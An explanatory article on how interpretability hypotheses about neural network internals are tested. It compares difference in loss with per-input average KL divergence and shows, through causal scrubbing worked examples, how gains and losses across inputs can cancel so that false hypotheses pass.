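# Difference in loss, cancellation and average KL divergence in tests of interpretability hypotheses

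## How a claim about a network's internals is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts are involved and what information each part carries. Researchers test claims about these internals by interfering with the network. If a claim implies that some internal change is harmless, they make the change and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

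Researchers can test a claim about a network's internals by changing the network in a way that should not affect its behavior if the claim is true. The result depends on how they measure whether the behavior changed. One common measure, the difference in loss, compares the network's average loss on a task before and after the change. Another, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the network's outputs before and after the change on each input, then averages the discrepancies. A false claim can pass by the difference in loss but fail by the average KL divergence, because increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

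### Output distributions and losses

A language model reads a piece of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. For an input x, the network computes one number for every token it could produce. These numbers are the logits, and they can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

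p(y|x) = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all possible answers

The resulting probabilities form the model's output distribution. For three possible answers with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A classifier works the same way, with a short list of labels instead of a vocabulary.

To score a prediction, researchers need a labelled example, which is an input paired with its correct answer. The cross-entropy loss on that example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the case above, the loss is 0.41 if the first answer is correct, 1.41 if the second is and 2.41 if the third is. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls, reaching 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

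The loss on an example depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If the first answer is correct, a model could shift all of the remaining 0.335 probability onto the second answer and its loss would stay at 0.41. The usual single measure of a model's performance is its average loss over a dataset.

### Circuits and hypotheses

Researchers describe the inside of a network as a graph. The nodes are components, such as neurons or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text). The edges show which components feed into which others. A component's activation is the value it produces on a particular input.

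A circuit is a subset of these components that is claimed to carry out a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes the idea behind such claims, that a small subnetwork performs most of the computation for a given capability. It proposes tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

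A mechanistic hypothesis can also describe what a network's parts compute, as well as which parts matter. The claim that an attention head checks whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses rules out much more than the claim that only three particular heads matter.

### Three ways to remove a component

The simplest way to test a claim that a component does not matter is to overwrite its activation, which researchers call ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input from the dataset.

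Zero ablation has the weakest justification because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, nothing makes zero a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation is common in work on circuits. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) runs a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its mean and letting the circuit itself compute as usual.

The case for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in December 2022. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries none of the information about the current input that the task requires. The rest of the network may still rely on activations of a typical size and spread. Resampling keeps that spread and breaks only the link to the current input, whereas replacing the activation with zero or its mean can give the component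 a value it never takes in normal use.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives two examples of what can go wrong. Suppose one module of a model does nothing useful, but the model happens to predict too high a number whenever that module is at its mean activation. Mean ablation then makes the module look important on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and improves the score on data where they are too low.

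Another example is a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but learned in training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Setting M2's activation to zero triggers the fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 appears unused. Performance does drop when M2's activation is replaced with its activation from another input, because this does not trigger the fallback.

Resampling is also the harder test to pass in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and reports that, in early results, satisfying even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder. It defends mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help it. That is plausible as a general tendency, but it may not hold for a particular circuit.

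### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating a component tests whether it matters. Causal scrubbing extends resampling to test hypotheses about what each component computes. The researcher supplies a graph of the network, a smaller graph of human-readable quantities, and a correspondence that matches each quantity to a component. The network's graph can differ from its original layout as long as it is extensionally equivalent to the network, meaning it gives the same output on every input considered.

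Redwood Research's own small example has inputs made of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components A and B read the numbers, a further component C also computes something from the input, and D combines A, B and C into a prediction of the label. The hypothesis has four parts:

- A represents whether the first number is greater than 3.
- B represents whether the second number is greater than 3.
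- D represents whether at least one of those conditions holds.
- C and the third number make no difference.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. First, a component's activation on one input can replace its activation on another if the claimed quantity has the same value for both. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. D's activations can also be swapped, because at least one condition holds for each input, but B's cannot, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. Second, anything irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. This includes C's activation, the second and third numbers as inputs to A, and the first and third numbers as inputs to B.

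Causal scrubbing makes swaps of both kinds throughout the network in a single run, working backwards from the output. With invented numbers, one run goes like this:

1. Draw a reference example at random, say (5, 6, 7, True). Keep its label for scoring.
2. On this example "at least one number exceeds 3" is true. Draw a random example on which it is also true, say (1, 9, 2, True), and use that one to decide what D should receive.
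3. The first number is now 1, so A should represent "no". Draw an example whose first number is 3 or less, say (2, 7, 5, True). Let A read the 2, and take its other two numbers from an unrelated random example.
4. The second number in step 2 was 9, so B should represent "yes". Draw an example whose second number exceeds 3, say (0, 4, 8, True). Let B read the 4, and take its other two numbers from another random example.
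5. Compute C entirely on yet another random example.
6. Run D on these three activations and compute the loss of the output against the label from step 1.

Under the hypothesis, A carries a "yes" on the reference example but a "no" in the final run. The hypothesis allows this change because it says that D passes on only whether at least one condition holds, and B still supplies a "yes". If A also depended on the third number, the random value there would change A's activation and could make the prediction worse.

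The researcher repeats the whole run many times and averages the losses to get the scrubbed loss. The network with all these swaps in place is the scrubbed model. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed loss should be close to the original model's average loss. Mixing so many inputs requires recomputing a component once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

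### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of 0.52 means little without something to compare it with. Chan and colleagues therefore rescale it:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the original model's loss after the labels are shuffled, so that each output is scored against the correct answer to some other input. This is also the scrubbed loss for the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. A result of 100% means the scrubbed model's average loss equals the original's, and 0% means it equals the baseline.

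The researchers applied the formula to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The original model is almost perfect on the test data, with a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30. One hypothesis was that three attention heads determine the classification, with two checking that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the third checking that the nesting is valid at every position. The scrubbed loss was 0.52, so the hypothesis recovered (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%. When the researchers added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the scrubbed loss fell to 0.30 and the recovered share rose to 93%. A much more detailed hypothesis, which also specified where the heads get their information, had a scrubbed loss of 1.22 and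 recovered 72%.

The shuffled-label baseline makes these percentages sound better than they are. A confident model scored against the wrong labels is confidently wrong, and Chan and colleagues note that an uninformed but calibrated guess would do better. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which the formula converts into 87%. The detailed account scores 72%, so the network scrubbed according to it does worse than a constant guess. The account may still have value, because a scrubbed model can stay very confident and incur a large loss on each error, but the figure does not mean that 72% of the mechanism has been explained. Chan and colleagues use the percentage to help compare hypotheses and say that it has little meaning as a fraction. One of the method's developers wrote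 a few months after publication that they did not really know what the numbers meant.

The figure can also fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the original loss is 0.50 and the baseline, from shuffled labels, is 2.00. A scrubbed loss of 2.30 is worse than the baseline and gives −20%. A scrubbed loss of 0.35 gives 110%, because the altered model does better than the original. A figure above 100% can occur when the parts that the hypothesis dismisses push the model, on balance, towards wrong answers, so that scrambling them helps. The parentheses model can hardly improve in this way because its loss is already near zero, but a model that makes real mistakes can improve much more.

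The faithfulness score for circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has the same form as loss recovered, with the fully ablated model as its baseline and any measure of performance in place of the loss. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01. The paper explains that a score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit together tend to suppress the answer. A score above 1 is therefore evidence that the altered model and the original differ.

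### What a pass establishes

One of causal scrubbing's developers later wrote, in a comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, that they regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* evaluates the method on small artificial graphs whose workings were known in advance. The developer prefers to describe the procedure as working out a strong prediction of the hypothesis, which is that making all these swaps together will leave the average result unchanged. The researcher then checks whether the prediction holds. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't distinguish it from other hypotheses that make the same prediction.

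Causal scrubbing can expose some wrong hypotheses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a test on a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, scrubbed under 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Swapping the first two digits, which makes no substantive difference, left the scrubbed loss at about zero. Other wrong orders raised the loss, and it rose further as more steps in the hypothesis were wrong.

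False or empty hypotheses can still do well. A hypothesis that treats every detail of every activation as important permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. If no other input in the dataset shares the property that a hypothesis names, there is nothing to swap in. A claimed feature may also correlate closely with the one the network uses. The parentheses hypothesis that recovered 88% was wrong about two of its three heads, and Chan and colleagues remark that no one could have known from that result alone that it needed correcting. The swaps may also lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, so that the changes cancel in the average.

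In the parentheses experiment, the average loss hid a large difference between two kinds of input, even though nothing cancelled. The scrubbed loss of 0.52 combined a loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings with a loss of 1.31 on balanced ones. That single figure does not show that the scrubbed model was strongly biased towards answering "unbalanced".

A researcher who has run both models therefore has a choice about the order of two operations. Write p(y|x) for the original model's output distribution and q(y|x) for the altered model's. One option is to average first and compare afterwards:

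difference in loss = average loss of q − average loss of p

The other is to compare first, input by input, and average afterwards:

average discrepancy = average over x of the distance between p(y|x) and q(y|x)

where "distance" stands for any measure that is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they do not, such as the KL divergence. Redwood Research chose to compare averages. Under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one commenter asked whether taking the absolute change in loss on each example would remove the problem of cancellation. Another asked why the method did not compare the two models' output distributions directly.

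## How a false hypothesis passes when gains offset losses

The original model has loss a on an input, the altered model has loss b on the same input, and E is the average over the dataset. The size of the difference in loss is |E[a − b]|, and the mean absolute change in loss is E|a − b|.

The difference in loss can be much smaller than the mean absolute change in loss, because increases on some inputs offset decreases on others in the average. This is called cancellation. Suppose the altered model's loss is higher by 1 on half of the inputs and lower by 1 on the other half. The difference in loss is 0, but the mean absolute change is 1.

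More generally, let I be the total of all increases in loss divided by the number of inputs, and let D be the same for all decreases. Then:

size of the difference in loss = |I − D|

mean absolute change in loss = I + D

The results agree only if all the changes go in the same direction. When I and D are equal, the difference in loss is zero, however large they both are. The mean absolute change is therefore a stricter test. If it is zero, the difference in loss must be zero too, but the reverse is not true. Some other methods of testing hypotheses about a network compute an error on each input and then average them, so they are stricter than causal scrubbing in this respect.

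### Two false hypotheses that pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Jérémy Scheurer and four colleagues, March 2023) includes two worked examples of cancellation in tests on artificial graphs.

In the simpler example, each input is a pair of bits, and the four possible pairs are equally common. The correct label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. The loss is the absolute error, so it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

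If only the second bit mattered, it would be harmless to run the model on any other input with the same second bit. Causal scrubbing makes exactly that swap. For the input 00, it runs the model on 00 or 10 with equal probability, and the model returns 0 or 1 accordingly. The same happens for every input:

| Input | Correct label | Original output | Original error | Scrubbed output | Average scrubbed error | Change |
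|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0 |

The scrubbed model's output is a coin toss, because the one bit it reads now comes from a random input. It is wrong half the time, as the original model was, so the average error is still 0.5. The mean absolute change, however, is 0.5. When Scheurer and colleagues ran the test with 10,000 resamples, they measured an average error of 0.50 for the original model and 0.51 for the scrubbed one, and attributed the gap to sampling noise.

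They describe this result as 100% loss recovered. Strictly, the formula is undefined here, because shuffling the labels also gives an error of 0.50, which makes the denominator zero. One could also object that a model no better than chance has no performance to explain. Their other example avoids both problems.

Here each input is a list of whole numbers. The last is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The correct label is the sum of the list, but the model returns the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number makes no difference.

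Causal scrubbing may therefore replace the last number with the one from any other input. Take the list 4, 9, 6, 1, which sums to 20. The original model returns 22. If a −1 replaces the final 1, the model adds up 18, adds its usual 2 and returns 20, which is correct. For the list 4, 9, 6, −1, which sums to 18, the opposite replacement makes the model return 22, and the error rises to 4. There are four equally likely cases:

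| True last number | Replacement | Original error | Scrubbed error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average error stays at 2, while the mean absolute change is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. The model is much better than chance, since shuffling the labels gives an error of 6.0. Loss recovered is (6.0 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 100%, even though the hypothesis treats a number the model uses on every input as irrelevant.

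The exact tie depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the original model would have a loss of 4, and the scrubbed model would have a loss of (4 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 6. For lists of four numbers, shuffled labels would give a loss of about 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still recover about 96% of the loss, and few researchers would reject a hypothesis with that score.

### Why errors in the original model leave room

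The difference in loss ranked hypotheses sensibly in the same researchers' test with 24 addition orders. The graph added its digits correctly, so its loss was 0 on every input, and swaps could only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. With no decreases to offset the increases, the mean absolute change and the difference in loss were equal.

This suggests a general limit on cancellation. Losses such as cross-entropy and absolute error cannot fall below zero, so altering the model can reduce the loss on an input by at most the original model's loss on that input. D therefore cannot exceed the original model's average loss. If the increases and decreases offset exactly, the mean absolute change is at most twice that average. Redwood Research's parentheses classifier has an average loss of 0.0003, so if the altered model's average loss matched it exactly, the mean absolute change could be at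 most 0.0006. In the example with the sum plus 2, the limit is 4 and the actual change is 1.

Language models leave much more room for gains to offset losses than the parentheses classifier does. Ordinary text is not fully predictable, so even an excellent model has an average loss well above zero.

A well-trained model can also have a high loss because of the data researchers choose for the test. In an example from a commenter on the appendix to Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post, a network has learned to compute sin(x) almost perfectly. A researcher then tests a hypothesis on an unusual subset of the data, in which every label is 0, and the scrubbed network computes cos(x).

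Over a full cycle, sin²(x) and cos²(x) both average 0.5, so both networks have the same mean squared error against the labels, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the squared error on individual inputs changes, rising from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and falling from 1 to 0 at x = 90°. The mean absolute change over the cycle is about 0.64.

One of the method's developers replied that researchers can choose what to explain. Someone who wants to know why the network computes sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). Someone who measures squared error against labels of 0 is asking why the network's loss on those labels is so high, and cos(x) has the same loss. The commenter answered that the researcher would already have to know that the network computes sin(x). With a real network, whose inputs and outputs are too complicated to plot, a researcher would see only the matching losses.

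The reply is right that the number means the two networks have the same average error. But that match would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know how the network produces its outputs.

### A false hypothesis that raises the score

In the examples so far, the gains and losses come from the same false claim, but they can also come from separate mistakes. If one false claim gives the altered model a lower average loss than the original, a researcher can leave something important out of the hypothesis elsewhere and still get an average loss that matches the original's.

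Redwood Research shows how a false claim can do this with an invented game. Each input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, which are equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that takes a specific calculation to work out. The model can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", and it scores points as follows:

| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
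|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Suppose the model cannot compute hashes. Its best strategy in EASY mode is to guess, which scores an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. Guessing in HARD mode would lose an average of 5 points, so it answers "I don't know" in that mode and scores 0. Its overall average is 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing groups inputs that should produce the same answer under this hypothesis. For example, the group for the answer 1 contains HARD inputs whose correct answer is 1 and EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. The two kinds of input are equally common, and any input in the group can replace any other.

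When a HARD input whose correct answer is 1 is scored, half of the time its replacement is another HARD input, and the model answers "I don't know" for 0 points. The other half of the time, the replacement is an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original input and earns 10 points. The average score in HARD mode therefore rises from 0 to 5.

On EASY inputs, the model's average score falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of the time the replacement is a HARD input and the score is 0. Otherwise the model makes the same guess as it did originally, which scores 0.5 on average. Across both modes, the scrubbed model scores (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the original 0.25.

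The improvement comes from the researcher's hypothesis. Sorting the HARD inputs by their correct answers requires computing the hashes, which the model cannot do, and the choice of replacement gives the model information about those answers.

On its own, this hypothesis fails a comparison of averages, because the scrubbed model averages 2.625 points and the original averages 0.25. It would look excellent only to someone who treats a higher score as a better explanation. But the gain of 2.375 points can hide another mistake. Suppose the model also plays a second game, in which one component adds 2.375 points a round. If a hypothesis includes the false claim about hashes and also wrongly treats that component as irrelevant, the gain from the first error offsets the loss from the second. The original and scrubbed models then both average 2.625 points, so both false claims pass the test.

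The hash game is contrived, but Redwood Research describes two ways real networks could produce a similar surplus. In one, some components suppress a rule of thumb when it does not apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, suppressing it only does harm. A hypothesis that ignores the suppressing components then overstates how much the rule contributes, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits useful components.

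The other case involves noise. Suppose the same random error, with a variance of 1, reaches the output by two routes. The sum is twice the original error, so its variance is 4. If a hypothesis treats the routes as unrelated, causal scrubbing samples them separately, and the variance of their sum is 2. Under squared error, the noise then adds half as much to the scrubbed model's loss as it does to the original's. Redwood Research cites one of its own experiments on the parentheses classifier as a real example.

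### Evidence from a trained language model

None of this shows how often cancellation misleads researchers in practice. Scheurer and colleagues say they make no claim about how likely their examples are to occur in trained networks. They advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task and recommend looking at loss recovered on individual samples. Researchers at Redwood Research told them they had already started looking at the loss on individual samples.

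Some evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers score the circuit by its logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. They express this as a percentage of the original model's logit difference, so 100% means the two match and a negative percentage usually means the circuit prefers the wrong name.

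The circuit's discoverers averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing the percentage, and reported 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) instead computes the percentage for each prompt. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues warn that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its average depends at least partly on results far above 100% offsetting results below 0%.

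The more recent *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) concludes that such variation is largely benign and that extreme scores often come from the definition of the measure rather than from defects in the circuit. It studied a similar ratio and found that the worst scores tend to occur on inputs where the original model's effect is small. Dividing by a small number turns a modest gap into a huge percentage. If the original model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the ratio is 500%, although the gap is only 0.08.

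This is a good reason to discount the outliers of tens of thousands of percent, and perhaps some of the negative scores, but the circuit still does not match the model on every prompt. The size of the mismatch is easier to judge from the unnormalized gaps in logit difference on individual prompts.

### Hypotheses that match every output

A wrong account of a model can also pass because it is extensionally equivalent to what the model does, which is easy to confuse with cancellation. Quicksort and mergesort are extensionally equivalent because both turn any list into the same sorted list, though they use different steps.

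Scheurer and colleagues tested a graph that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1 divided by the first is less than 1 divided by the second. The hypothesis was that the graph checks whether the first digit is greater than the second. These checks always agree for positive numbers. The scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels, even though the graph never compares the digits directly.

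In the XOR example, the scrubbed model's outputs differ from the original's, but the average difference in loss doesn't show this. Comparing the outputs on individual inputs exposes the false hypothesis. In the two-digit example, scrubbing changes no outputs, so no comparison of them, including one based on KL divergence, can expose a wrong belief about how the graph compares the digits.

A more detailed hypothesis can make errors easier to detect. If a researcher claims only that some part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing treats that part as a single unit and does not reveal which algorithm it uses. If the researcher instead assigns each step of quicksort to a component, the resulting swaps would disrupt a network that uses mergesort, and the hypothesis would fail.

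The choice of inputs matters too. A researcher who tested only positive digits would not know that the two checks disagree when one number is negative and the other is positive. For −1 and 2, the reciprocals are −1 and 0.5, so the graph would output "yes", although −1 is not greater than 2. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

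Trained language models can also have several explanations that work about equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a single discovered circuit does not uniquely identify the mechanism. The circuits are not exactly equivalent on every input, but their performance gives little basis for choosing between them.

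### Comparing losses input by input

The mean absolute change exposes both of Scheurer and colleagues' false hypotheses. However, causal scrubbing runs the same input many times with different random swaps. If a researcher averages the changes across those runs before taking the absolute value, they can still cancel within a single input.

Suppose the last number in the sum example can also be 0. For an input that ends in 0, a replacement of −1 gives an error of 1, a replacement of 0 gives 2, and a replacement of +1 gives 3. The average is 2, the same as the original error, so the replacements seem to have no effect on this input. Taking the absolute value of the change in error on each run, before averaging, shows changes of 1, 0 and 1.

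Another approach is to search for the swaps that make a hypothesis look worst. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, each of which rules out some swaps. If the average then changes a lot, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

In the XOR example, the adversary can add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 can then no longer replace each other, so each keeps its original error of 1. The inputs 00 and 10 can still replace each other and have an average error of 0.5. The overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it no longer matches the original average.

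Letting an adversary choose which inputs exchange their last numbers does not work in the original sum example, because replacing +1 with −1 is still as likely as the reverse, so the changes cancel. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested a harsher test that does work, using the single worst replacement the hypothesis permits. If every last number becomes +1, the error is 2 for half of the inputs and 4 for the other half, and the average rises to 3. However, one co-author of the post expected that a worst-case measure may reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

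All of these tests still measure outputs by their loss, and two different outputs can have the same loss. At x = 135°, sin(x) is 0.71 and cos(x) is −0.71. If the label is 0, both have a squared error of 0.5, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the loss even on that single input. Detecting the change requires comparing the outputs directly. KL divergence does this for probability distributions.

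## What average KL divergence measures and why it cannot cancel across inputs

On a single input x, the KL divergence from the original model's output distribution p(y|x) to the altered model's, q(y|x), is:

KL(p‖q) = sum over y of p(y|x) × ln(p(y|x) / q(y|x))

The logarithm is positive if the altered model gives an answer less probability than the original did, and negative if it gives the answer more. Each logarithm counts in proportion to the original model's probability, so halving the probability of a likely answer matters more than halving that of an unlikely one. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and cross-entropy loss has the same unit. The average KL divergence is the mean over the dataset:

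average KL = E_x [sum over y of p(y|x) × ln(p(y|x) / q(y|x))]

This formula doesn't use labels. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used average KL to decide which of a network's connections to leave out of a circuit. They point out that it works for any next-token prediction task, whereas a logit difference requires someone to choose a right and a wrong answer first.

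Average KL can be read as a measure of how quickly an observer could tell, from answers sampled from the original model, which of the two models produced them. It is the expected logarithm, per answer, of the ratio between the answer's probability under the original model and its probability under the altered one. At 0.01 nats, it takes about 100 answers before the original model is typically 2.7 times as probable a source as the altered one. Equivalently, average KL is the extra loss the altered model would incur if the labels were sampled from the original model.

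### Why the average cannot cancel

Some terms in the sum over answers are negative, so it is not obvious that the total never is. The proof rests on the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Take the answers to which the original model gives some probability, and set t = q/p for each:

−KL(p‖q) = sum of p × ln(q/p) ≤ sum of p × (q/p − 1) = sum of q − sum of p ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

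The last step holds because the original model's probabilities add up to 1 over these answers and the altered model's add up to at most 1. The KL divergence is therefore zero or more. It is zero only if q/p = 1 for every answer in the sum. In that case the altered model's probabilities over those answers also add up to 1, so the two distributions are identical.

KL divergence is never negative, so its average over a dataset is zero only if the two models' output distributions match on every input. A discrepancy on one input adds to the average, and no other input can offset it.

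A small example shows how average KL divergence differs from the difference in loss. Inputs A and B are equally common, the possible answers are 1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 for both inputs. The original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B, and the altered model gives it 0.4 on A and 0.8 on B.

| Input | Original probability of 1 | Altered probability of 1 | Original loss | Altered loss | Change in loss | KL divergence |
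|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.916 | +0.693 | 0.335 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.223 | −0.693 | 0.382 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0 | 0.358 |

On input A, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335. On input B, it is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or −0.277 + 0.659 = 0.382. Within each input, the negative term offsets only part of the positive one unless the distributions match. The average KL divergence is therefore about 0.358 nats, even though the difference in loss is 0.

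KL divergence rules out cancellation across inputs only when the researcher computes it on each input before averaging. In this example, both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.6, so a researcher who first averaged each model's output distributions over the inputs and then took the KL divergence between the two averages would get 0.

### What a small value guarantees

Two trained networks almost never match exactly, so in practice a researcher has to interpret a small positive number. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a statement about probabilities. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any answer or set of answers. On every input:

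total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

The average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of the numbers' average, so the same bound holds between average KL and average total variation. If average KL is 0.01, average total variation is at most √0.005, or about 0.071, so the probability of any answer changes by at most 7.1 percentage points on average. In the example with inputs A and B, the total variation is 0.4 on both inputs, and the bound is √(0.358/2), or 0.423.

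Because of the square root, the bound shrinks slowly as average KL falls. Getting it down to one percentage point requires an average KL of 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats or more the bound is useless, since total variation cannot exceed 1.

Markov's inequality limits how many inputs can have a large divergence. If average KL is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of inputs can reach 1 nat and at most 10% can reach 0.1 nats, because any larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. A divergence of 1 nat occurs, for example, when the original model is certain of an answer and the altered model gives it a probability of about 37%.

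This reasoning works only for a quantity that is never negative, so an average difference in loss of 0.01 sets no such limit. A small average KL still allows large errors on rare inputs, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports the maximum and high percentiles of the KL divergence instead of its mean.

Both bounds apply only to the inputs and alterations included in the average. Testing a circuit on one kind of sentence therefore gives no bound for another kind.

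### Other measures that cannot cancel

Like KL divergence, any measure that is never negative on a single input cannot cancel across inputs, as long as the researcher computes it on each input before averaging. These measures differ in what counts as a match.

The absolute change in loss on an input is zero whenever both models give the correct answer the same probability, even if their other probabilities differ. Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first answer is correct, the loss is 0.693 in both cases and the absolute change is 0. But the probabilities of the two wrong answers have swapped, so the KL divergence is 0.416 nats. That swap could be the main evidence about a circuit that ranks those two answers.

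*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses a more general form. It averages the absolute or squared gap between the original model's score and the circuit's on each example, where the score can be any measure of performance. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The result depends on which score is used. In the three-answer example, the gap is 0 if the score is the probability of the correct answer. If the score is the first answer's probability minus the second's, the two scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.3.

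The same paper also proposes an equivalence test in which better results on some inputs can offset worse results on others. The test checks whether the circuit outperforms the original model on about half of the examples, as one would expect if the two were equally good. The altered model in the example with inputs A and B would pass, because it does better on one input and worse on the other. Even though the test allows offsetting, all four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers failed it, while two circuits hard-coded into a model passed.

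The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, as KL does, but has an upper limit. It measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them, m = (p + q)/2:

normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence = (KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)) / (2 ln 2)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It is the same whichever distribution comes first.

A coarser option is to compare only each model's top-ranked answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives the model a list of candidate answers for each prompt, records its top choice, and checks whether the circuit makes the same choice, right or wrong. This differs from comparing accuracies. On inputs A and B, the original model is right only on A and the altered one only on B, so their accuracies match but they never agree. In the three-answer example, they agree completely because both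 rank the first answer highest.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure of agreement, interchange intervention accuracy, which tests a hypothesis's predictions about activation swaps that should change the output. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. A researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, but replaces the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two with its value from a run on 1, 2 and 3. The hypothesis predicts an output of 3 + 6 = 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction.

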